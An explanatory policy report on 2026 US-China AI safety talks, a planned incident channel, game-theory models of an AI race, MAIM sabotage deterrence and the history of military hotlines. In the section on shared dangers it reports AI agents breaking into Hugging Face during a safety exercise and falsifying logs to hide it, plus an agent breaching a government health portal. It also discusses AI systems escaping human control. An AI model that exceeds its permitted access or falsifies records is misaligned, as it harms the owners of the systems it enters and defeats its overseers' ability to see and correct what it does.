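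Trump's position is unclear because during the same trip he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He may object to rules made by many countries but not to a private understanding with Xi. The phrase "the two of us" fits that reading, as does Kratsios's distinction between diplomacy and global governance. But "anything to control" the technology would also cover guardrails agreed by two countries. Until somebody drafts them, the guardrails are a statement of intent. If they became limits on what companies or governments may do, they would be rules of conduct, which neither government has so far accepted for AI.

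### The military promise

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding about AI in war, which he ranked among the major achievements of the trip. His wording shifted during the interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

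The first version covers every military decision that involves AI, even a drone's choice of target. The other two cover only large operations, which no government is likely to hand over to a machine anyway. Bessent did not say which version the two leaders had discussed.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, published a few days after the talks, reports that no written statement released afterward included the promise. Xinhua's report also omits it, and no Chinese official is known to have confirmed it. The White House does not seem to have issued a fact sheet on Shenzhen like the one it published in September. The evidence for the promise is therefore one interview with a treasury secretary, who does not run the armed forces.

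Earlier American claims about Xi have a mixed record. In May, Bessent said the two governments would talk about AI, and Beijing confirmed it within days. In September, the White House said Xi had agreed to the name "super intelligence", but Beijing kept using the old name. Such a claim may be accurate, or it may describe a courteous reply as an agreement.

The promise fits what China has said before. In the 2024 Lima statement, China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI in general. But Bessent's version also covers conventional forces, which the Lima statement left out. Chinese diplomats took more than a year to accept the narrower commitment, so it would be surprising if Xi had accepted the broader one at a single meeting and his government had then said nothing about it.

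A simpler explanation is that Xi made his usual remark about human control and the Americans took it to include the military. That is a guess, but it would explain both Bessent's confidence and Beijing's silence. Or Beijing may have agreed and preferred not to publicize it. Sullivan thought concern about Moscow had helped slow the Lima wording, and Vladimir Putin met both leaders during Trump's trip. That three-way meeting produced only an agreement to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

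Unless Beijing confirms the promise, Chinese commanders have no public commitment to keep, and Washington has no agreed text to cite if it thinks they have broken the promise.

### What exists in practice

Bessent leads the dialogue for the United States. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, describes him as the lead American official on relations with China and identifies He Lifeng as his counterpart in creating the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published a list of the other members or said which agencies will take part.

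Bessent and the vice-premier are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva in 2024. The vice-premier can instruct several ministries, unlike the head of a single foreign ministry department, and Bessent has direct access to the president. They also meet regularly, so the AI talks can continue without a special summit.

But both are economic officials, and neither runs a body that tests AI models. The Asia Society's complaint about generalists in Geneva could apply again unless specialists join the talks. The same officials also negotiate tariffs under a trade truce that the leaders extended in September by only two months beyond 10 November, so a failure over trade in January could end the AI talks too. The United States was also tightening its chip policy and announced new restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

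It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the governments counted the AI discussion in New York as an earlier one. VOA reported in October that the next round would probably take place around the APEC summit. Days before the summit, an Agence France-Presse preview in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, treated the leaders' own meeting as the AI talks.

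The leaders discussed AI on 19 November, but no agenda, delegation list or summary of a separate session between officials has become public. The two governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised November exchange, they may have held a separate round without publicity, or the round may not have happened.

According to VOA, analysts would have considered it a success if the two sides had held a first exchange of information about recent incidents, safety practices and their views of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit". There is no public evidence of even such an exchange, although governments would have reasons to keep it confidential.

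The incident channel does not appear to be open. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and the Agence France-Presse preview said Trump and Xi would try to bring the idea "closer to fruition". None of the reported remarks from Shenzhen suggests that they did. Neither government has said publicly who would answer a message or what would justify sending one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received.

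Xinhua's report from Shenzhen also does not mention a signing of the military memorandum. Trump and Xi could announce progress on both in December, when they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

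## Why would two rivals cooperate on AI safety at all?

The day after the White House announced the incident channel, Trump said he did not want to work more closely with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven or eight months that the best evidence supports. Eight weeks later, he promised joint guardrails with Xi.

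Some AI dangers would hurt both countries, and a government can try to reduce those dangers while still trying to win the competition. But precautions have drawbacks, and each country cares whether they will set it back more than its rival.

### Which dangers do the two sides share?

Neither government would gain from a runaway AI agent, a terrorist with a capable model, an accidental war or a system that nobody can control. Their interests differ over what each would have to give up to prevent these outcomes. That difference is smallest for runaway agents and largest for systems that nobody can control, with terrorist misuse and accidental war in between.

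An AI agent carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They then tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reported. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

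Officials have said little about this danger. The September texts do not define "incidents", and Xi's call for human control would cover AI agents but does not mention them. Still, neither country gains an advantage by letting its agents break into hospitals' systems, so better safeguards against this would do little to weaken either country's competitive position.

Washington has been much more explicit about misuse than Beijing, which has not publicly confirmed Bessent's protocol on non-state actors. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models, Bessent says* (2026). In his remarks on crime in Shenzhen, Xi praised cooperation against telecom and online fraud, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued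 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but did not connect it with AI models.

Both governments want their banks to keep working. But the obvious precaution, keeping the weights of dangerous models private, would hurt Chinese developers more than American ones. Washington has also begun to describe the problem less neutrally. On 20 November Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times. Beijing has little reason to help if Washington treats Chinese models as the threat and American superiority as the solution.

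The firmest joint statements address the risk of accidental military escalation, as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons did. In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", Global Times (2026) reported. Bessent's account is still the only source for what the leaders agreed on AI in conventional war, though Xi called in September for better communication between the two militaries to stop disagreements from escalating, according to Business Today.

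Cooperation is difficult because automation may help a military react faster, and neither side wants to be slower. The two also differ over openness. BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reported an American estimate of 500 operational Chinese warheads, against 1,770 deployed by the United States. A smaller force relies more on concealment, so China would give up more by explaining how its command system works.

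Loss of human control means that AI systems pursue goals people did not intend, and people can no longer stop them. The two governments sound most alike on this danger but would find it the hardest to act on together. Xi and Bessent have both called for people to stay in control of AI. But an effective precaution might require both countries to slow or limit their most capable models. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

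### When does restraint pay?

A small example shows why two rivals may not cooperate even when both dislike the same danger. Suppose each country can either race or restrain itself by holding back its most dangerous systems until it knows how to make them safe. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1.

If one or both sides race, each also bears an expected shared loss, *d*, which is the extra chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. The numbers are only illustrative.

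| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3 each | US: −*d*; China: 5 − *d* |
| **US races** | US: 5 − *d*; China: −*d* | 1 − *d* each |

Both countries face the same choice, so this paragraph works through only the American one. If China restrains, the United States gets 3 by restraining and 5 − *d* by racing, so racing is better whenever *d* is below 2. If China races, the United States gets −*d* by restraining and 1 − *d* by racing. Racing is then better by 1 however large *d* is, because the United States bears the shared loss either way.

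So when *d* is below 2, each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. At *d* = 1.5, each gets −0.5 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had cooperated.

When *d* is above 2, mutual restraint becomes stable, since neither side gains by racing if it is sure that the other will hold back. But mutual racing is stable too, so the right choice depends on trust. Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the chance that China will hold back. Restraint is worth 3*p* − *d*(1 − *p*) to the United States, and racing is worth 1 + 4*p* − *d*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *p* is 1/(*d* − 1) or more. That requires 67% confidence at *d* = 2.5 but only 25% at *d* = 5.

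If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 50, an extra 5% chance of it makes *d* equal to 2.5, and an extra 10% chance makes it 5. Doubling the perceived danger therefore cuts the trust a government needs from two-thirds to a quarter.

Dialogue can change how dangerous each side thinks racing is (*d*), for instance if the two governments compare test results or discuss real incidents. It can also change how likely each thinks the other is to hold back (*p*). In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials reportedly treated runaway AI as an academic worry, which implies a low *d*. Trump's remark about brakes gave Beijing reason to assume a low *p*. If Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 5%, *d* would have to reach 21 before restraint made sense for them.

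Each government also has to judge what the other believes. If Washington fears losing control of AI but thinks Beijing does not, that fear will do little to encourage cooperation, because Washington will expect Beijing to race.

The example leaves out a lot. It treats the two countries as equals, although the one that is ahead may value restraint differently from the one behind. Each side moves only once, while real governments can watch each other and adjust. The example also assumes that each side can eventually see what the other did, but checking restraint on AI is hard. Finally, it treats each country as a single player, though private companies build the models and compete with one another at home.

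The model also keeps *d* the same whether one country races or both do. In reality, a second racer would probably add to the danger by pressuring the first to cut corners. If the second racer added more than 1 to the expected loss, a country would do better to restrain itself even if its rival was certain to race.

### Why a warning is easier than restraint

A government that restrains itself may let its rival take the lead, but it can send a warning after an incident without giving up its chips, its models or its pace of work. The warning may embarrass it, and it may have to reveal that a system failed or how an intruder got in. These harms are real but small compared with falling behind.

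A warning can also benefit the sender when the other side offers nothing in return. Suppose an American company's AI agents accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital. Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack, even if Beijing would never do the same. If the warning prevents retaliation, Washington benefits directly, so its decision to send one does not depend on a high *p*.

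Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, similarly told The Straits Times that an alert system does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, only to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. That is true of sending a warning, but the government that receives one still has to decide whether to believe it.

The publicised break-ins of 2026 also show that the arrangement would serve Chinese interests as well as American ones. They involved an American company's agents, so the first use of a working channel might well have been for the US government to explain itself to China.

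### The case for expecting useful cooperation

The case for expecting results from the talks doesn't depend on the two governments becoming friends. In its most ambitious form, the case is that racing is a bad bet even for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. The paper accepts most of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI may come soon, but argues that racing is still against a country's self-interest.

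One argument for cooperation is that racing makes safety work harder. Developers can test whether a model is dangerous, but the test is of little use if competition prevents them from stopping when a model fails. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Other safeguards depend on legislation and negotiation, which better models would not speed up by much. These include an understanding between the United States and China that would keep the loser of a race from starting a war.

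Supporters of racing often assume that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be enough. A country might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could close the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. An exceptionally fast leap in capability might create such a lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controlled the AI.

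They put this into tables like the one above. In the first table, a country that races alone gets 4 and one that holds back alone gets 0, while each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because winning may bring less than expected. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

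That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In their final table, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival restrains and better if the rival races, so a nervous government would race. The argument becomes much stronger if extinction or a similar disaster would be worse than a rival's victory, a possibility they deliberately leave out of the table.

Their account is also out of date. In July 2025 they could argue that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. In November 2026, one day after meeting Xi, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." A leader who believes that will not slow down much just because two philosophers doubt how much the winner would gain.

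The case for cooperation holds up better when it is limited to dangers where the precautions hardly affect the race. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, although Chan thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Bessent made a similar point in May, saying the United States was able to talk to China because the Americans were ahead, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *US can hold AI talks with China*.

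This makes cooperation sensitive to how far ahead the United States is. If Chinese models caught up, Washington might lose the confidence that allowed it to talk. Beijing, meanwhile, has reason to ask whether talks that begin while the United States is ahead are meant to keep it ahead. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage.

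### Relative advantage, secrecy and bad faith

Sceptics point out that rivals care about their position as well as their safety, so a country may reject a measure that makes both safer if it helps the other more. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for a slowdown in a September essay, wrote in it that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, adds that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side has accepted its current position.

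*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would hit all players alike. Because the harm from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, it cancels out when a player compares waiting with going ahead. Greater danger therefore deters no one and only widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the conditions in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it.

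The small example has a similar region. When *d* is between 1 and 2, both countries race and end up below zero. But the shared loss cancels out of a country's decision only if its own restraint would not reduce that loss. This may be the case if the rival will race anyway. If the rival would hold back in return, restraint removes the danger, and the size of the danger matters again. The model is therefore a strong argument against relying on fear alone, but a weaker one against trying to build trust.

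It also has little bearing on warnings, which barely change either country's chances in the race. Bessent himself said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who thinks the alert system is easily achievable, told The Straits Times that it would change little "in terms of actually dialling back competition". Supporters of a limited channel can accept that, because the channel isn't meant to slow the race.

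Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. A rival may learn how to build or use a dangerous model from the best evidence that it is dangerous. An honest report of a break-in may expose an unpatched flaw. Trump's refusal to "open it up" reflects this problem. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

But governments can choose how much to tell. A government can say that an agent has escaped, which systems it has reached and that nobody ordered it to attack, without handing over the model or its training methods. Ambitious agreements to restrain AI development are much harder to reconcile with secrecy than a basic warning system is, because a rival will want proof that restricted work isn't continuing in a closed laboratory.

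The third worry is bad faith. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another's. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation groundless. Sceptics can reasonably ask why Washington should share safety information with a government it suspects of tolerating theft. Beijing, in turn, suspects that the United States uses safety to justify holding China back, while some Americans think China uses safety talks as leverage over chips.

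The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel seventeen days after the accusation. Mutual suspicion evidently did not prevent a promise, though it may still prevent the two sides from using the channel well. A dishonest government could order a cyberattack and then blame a runaway agent. The other side would still have to check that claim against its own evidence, and the message would leave it worse off only if it believed the claim too readily.

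Agreements that require sacrifice are less protected against cheating. If one side restrains itself and the other only pretends to, the honest side loses ground it may never recover. Bad faith is therefore a good reason to start with arrangements in which cheating does little damage, rather than to refuse all arrangements.

### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Some theorists think the two countries could restrain each other without trust, by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

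The argument begins with a state that sees a rival close to building superintelligence, here meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. The rival may dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Either way, the threatened state has a reason to stop the project. It could start with a cyberattack or secretly corrupt the model, and in an extreme case destroy data centres. A rival that expects this has less to gain from trying to build superintelligence.

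In the example, the threat lowers the payoff of 5 that a country expects from racing alone. If that payoff falls below 3, mutual restraint is stable even when *d* is zero, so the two governments would not need to agree about the danger of AI. They would still have to avoid the other stable outcome, in which both race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that this kind of deterrence requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be sufficiently able to sabotage it. Visibility is the harder condition to meet. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find progress towards superintelligence harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or attack because it wrongly believed one had occurred. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

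A wrong guess could do great harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are open to carefully designed deterrence, but they count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A strike on a data centre during such a crisis could look like the start of a wider attack.

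Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They argue that states will want to sabotage their rivals whether or not anyone approves, so the sensible course is to add stabilising measures that turn this threat into deterrence. This is a serious answer, because critics of MAIM have to explain what a frightened government would do instead. It does not explain how a state would see what its rival is doing, although *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that states could deliberately increase both visibility and the capacity for sabotage.

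Deterrence would still need communication, because a threat works only if the rival knows what would trigger it. Two governments that refuse to describe their work or their limits to each other are likely to guess wrong. Deterrence would also strain an incident channel. If sabotage were an accepted tool, a country whose data centre failed would have to wonder whether the cause was an accident or an attack, and a saboteur would have good reason to call it an accident.

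## How have US-China military hotlines and crisis agreements performed?

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and have since added several military agreements. In calm periods their officers meet and talk without much trouble. But in some of the worst moments, American officials tried to call and nobody in Beijing would speak to them, even though the equipment worked.

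### What the agreements require

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set up a direct line in October 1997 and used it in May 1998 to discuss India's nuclear tests. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement dates from January 1998. UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, calls it the first confidence-building measure between the two countries' armed forces. The defence ministries added a telephone link in 2008, after the Chinese ministry resisted the idea for years.

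Two US-China memoranda signed in 2014 began with a suggestion Xi Jinping made to Barack Obama in June 2013. The matter became urgent in August 2014, when a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol aircraft over the South China Sea. Two working groups of officers then negotiated the final texts over eight weeks, in five week-long meetings, according to the essay *When Eagle Meets Dragon*.

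| Agreement | What each side undertakes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline, 1998 | To maintain a secure line between the two leaders | Whether the other leader takes the call |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | To hold a yearly meeting at general level, plus working groups, on safety at sea and in the air | How ships and aircraft should behave |
| Defence telephone link, 2008 | To maintain a secure line between the two defence ministries | Whether anyone answers, and how soon |
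| Memorandum on notifying major military activities, 2014 | To tell the other side about matters such as new defence policies, and to invite observers to exercises | Which activities to announce, since notice is voluntary |
| Memorandum on air and sea encounters, 2014, extended in 2015 | To keep a safe distance, communicate and avoid threatening manoeuvres | Whether the ship or aircraft should be there at all |

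On the scale introduced earlier, the maritime agreement is a regular dialogue, and the two phone lines and the notification memorandum are notification channels. The memorandum on encounters sets rules of conduct, which the two governments have not yet agreed on for AI. Neither memorandum is legally binding.

The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) refers to reducing the potential for "misunderstanding and miscalculation". But a government that wants to surprise its rival can choose not to announce an exercise.

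The memorandum on encounters has a different weakness. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), the two sides recognise that China is a party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and that the United States observes customary international law, but this wording leaves a serious dispute unresolved. The United States says that foreign forces may gather intelligence anywhere outside a country's territorial waters, which end 12 nautical miles from the coast. China objects to such work throughout its exclusive economic zone, which extends to 200 nautical miles.

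The rules cover how two pilots can fly safely near each other, but their governments disagree about whether one of them should be there. Soon after the memorandum appeared, The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called the rules a step forward but said they were unlikely to prevent some future incidents, because they did not address the two countries' fundamental differences.

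The 2014 text also lacked rules for encounters between aircraft, although one such encounter had prompted the negotiations. The two sides added them in a supplement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015), under which aircrews should avoid rude language and gestures. The same month, the United States complained of another unsafe interception, though a Pentagon spokesman quoted in The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015) saw no sign of a near collision.

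A separate September 2015 addition to the notification memorandum set out how to use the defence telephone link to notify the other side of a military crisis. On paper, the two militaries have therefore had a procedure for crisis calls for more than a decade.

### What happened in the crises

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office but had marked the office in the wrong place on its map. President Clinton wanted to apologise to President Jiang by telephone, but Jiang did not take a call until 14 May. China also suspended military contacts with the United States.

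Jiang eventually heard the apology, but his government never accepted the explanation that a very capable military had destroyed an embassy by mistake. Even a perfect connection would not have solved that problem, because Chinese leaders had no way to check the explanation.

The maritime agreement was tested on 1 April 2001, when a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan, an island province in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base, where the authorities detained its 24 crew members for 11 days.

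After the collision, American diplomats in Beijing waited about 12 hours for their first meeting at the foreign ministry. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but they reportedly did not take his calls. South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden talks help restore US-China defence dialogues* says the collision showed the limits of the maritime agreement only three years after it was signed. This is a little unfair, because the agreement provided for meetings and did not promise emergency communication.

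Military contacts between the two countries have broken off easily, but they resumed after each of these crises. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a history written for Congress, describes contacts as close in 1997–1998 and again in 2000, a year after the Belgrade embassy bombing.

A call in October 2020 went much better. American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack around the time of the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that no attack was coming. Li also took Milley's call in January 2021, after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

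No public evidence shows how great the danger was, so nobody can say that Milley's calls prevented a war. Still, crisis lines exist for calls like these, and the Chinese side answered. China had no new grievance at the time, and it needed the information Milley was offering.

The next crisis began in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded with large military exercises and cancelled calls between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the maritime agreement. Senior Chinese officers also left several calls from the Pentagon unanswered that week.

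China kept the hotline equipment after the visit and decided when to use it. Its published list named the three sets of talks but no telephone line, and the two defence ministers met in Cambodia that November. Some later accounts still say that China cut the hotline, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended it after the visit.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off the east coast of the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, but China refused to use the hotline. Several days later, China's defence ministry said the American action had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

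Joe Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore military communication, fifteen months after the cancellations. According to The Diplomat (2024), it resumed that December, when Charles Q. Brown, Milley's successor, held a video conference with General Liu Zhenli. The talks under the maritime agreement, which had lapsed in December 2021, did not resume until April 2024, according to *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024*, an article on the Vietnamese South China Sea site Nghiên cứu Biển Đông.

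In all four failures Beijing considered itself the injured party, and refusing to talk was one way to show it. None of the failures led to fighting, because diplomats found other routes and neither side wanted a war. That is only some comfort, because in these crises both sides had time to wait. A week of silence after the Belgrade bombing did little military harm, but even a 12-hour delay like the one in 2001 could be far too long if forces were already exchanging fire.

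### Have the rules made encounters safer?

The best figures come from the Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military, which records more than 180 "coercive and risky" interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. That is about one every four days, and more than in the whole previous decade. All of them took place after China had accepted the rules for aircraft.

Similar trouble occurred at sea in June 2023, when a Chinese warship crossed about 150 yards in front of the American destroyer USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait. According to a Center for Maritime Strategy commentary, this was ironic because Xi had once championed the agreement on avoiding such incidents.

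American officials reported far fewer dangerous interceptions in the months after Woodside. The rules were the same before and after the summit, so they cannot explain either the increase or the fall. More likely, Chinese pilots flew aggressively when their superiors wanted to pressure the United States and more carefully when the leadership wanted calm.

These counts are limited because the United States made them and decided what to call risky. China objects to the American flights themselves, and its own count of dangerous behaviour would probably begin with the number of American sorties. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reported that, after the maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese side said it opposed "close-in reconnaissance and harassment".

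The rules may still help in quieter times, because they give officers an agreed standard for reviewing the year's encounters. In November 2026 the two militaries met in Shanghai, reviewed how each had applied the rules and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that the American delegation came from several services, including the coastguard, and that the talks involved "operators", the people who run ships and aircraft.

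Working-level meetings can also continue while ministers are quarrelling. According to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, China refused a meeting of defence ministers in November 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks went ahead as planned. China had cancelled those talks two years earlier over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Meetings between officers may therefore continue during a dispute over arms sales, but Beijing can easily cancel them when it wants to send a stronger message.

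### Two theories of a hotline

American officials generally believe a hotline matters most when relations are at their worst, so they think neither side should disconnect it as a punishment. They assume that accidents will happen as long as the two militaries operate close together, and they want to stop an accident from becoming a war.

Many Chinese officials and strategists ask why American forces are operating near China at all, and they see an accident as the result of the decision to operate there. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, the United States prioritizes crisis management, while China focuses on crisis prevention. China largely takes prevention to mean that the United States should change what it does around Taiwan and in the South China Sea.

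On this view, guardrails can make things worse, because American commanders may take more risks if they know that a phone call will keep any accident from escalating. Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, said in March 2023 that if the United States kept speeding down the wrong path, "no amount of guardrails" would prevent a derailment. Three months later the defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to avoid incidents was for other countries' ships and aircraft to stay away.

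The Chinese argument is coherent, and economists make the same point about insurance. But it predicts that the United States would become more careful when the channels closed, and there is little sign that it did. Chinese fighters kept intercepting American aircraft between August 2022 and November 2023, so the aircraft were evidently still flying near China. Closing the channels seems to have removed some of the protection they offered without stopping the flights that China considered provocative.

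The United States has not fully followed its own theory either. It says that military communication should stand apart from politics, but it has used military contact to show disapproval. Congress passed a law in 1999 to restrict dealings with the Chinese armed forces. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese activity in the South China Sea. In 2023 China refused a US request for Li Shangfu to meet the US defence secretary, citing sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 and kept in place.

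China does not reject hotlines in general. Within days of that refusal, Li oversaw an agreement with Singapore that included a secure defence telephone link, according to USIP's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit*. Singapore, unlike the United States, does not fly surveillance missions along the Chinese coast. Beijing treats a hotline as a sign of a decent relationship, built on existing trust, so the line is least reliable in a confrontation, when Washington most wants it.

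Chinese officers also leave hotline calls unanswered because they have very little freedom to discuss a crisis with a foreigner before the leadership has settled on a position. The Chinese armed forces belong to the Communist Party and answer to its Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If an officer says that a collision looks like an accident and the leadership then decides to blame the Americans, he has made a dangerous political mistake, so it is safer for him not to answer.

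Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that the couple of times the Americans had used the hotline, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". The 12-hour wait after the EP-3 collision also fits this explanation, because Chinese leaders first had to find out what had happened, mostly from the military units involved, and then agree on what to say.

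American officers have more freedom, but it has limits. When Milley's calls to Li became public in 2021, some Republicans accused him of treason. He had to explain to Congress that civilian officials knew about the calls and that his job included reassuring the other side.

The problem in the EP-3 case was delay, but in the balloon case China refused a request for a call between ministers, and its ministry later gave a political reason. The two governments could reduce delay by authorising duty officers in advance to confirm receipt of messages and pass on basic facts. That would not help if the leadership had decided to stay silent, because no procedure can force a government to talk. The planned AI incident channel would face both delay and refusal.

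### The memorandum promised in September 2026

The latest addition is the memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that China announced after Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign it "as soon as possible", but no signing had been reported by early December. A South China Morning Post article published in the Korea Times on 3 December said that the two sides had been working to finalise the text and that differing views within the US administration had slowed progress.

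World Journal's *美中磋商軍事備忘錄 討論台海、核武應對 卻因這原因進展緩慢*, which also draws on South China Morning Post reporting, cites three sources who said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department seemed to disagree about what a US-China military memorandum under negotiation should cover. One source said that Beijing wanted to complete it while the Americans were divided over how far to take cooperation with China, which would reverse the two countries' usual roles.

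Beijing's eagerness makes sense if it believes contact should follow political trust, because a year with three friendly summits is then the right time to sign something. The title probably helps as well, since it contains both "communication", the American interest, and "prevention", the Chinese one. The word "prevention" may also explain some of Washington's hesitation. Officials there might worry that China would later cite a promise to prevent crises when it objected to American patrols or support for Taiwan. That is a guess, because none of the sources said what the objections were.

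The officials who already handle crisis communications between the two militaries are fairly junior. The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account.

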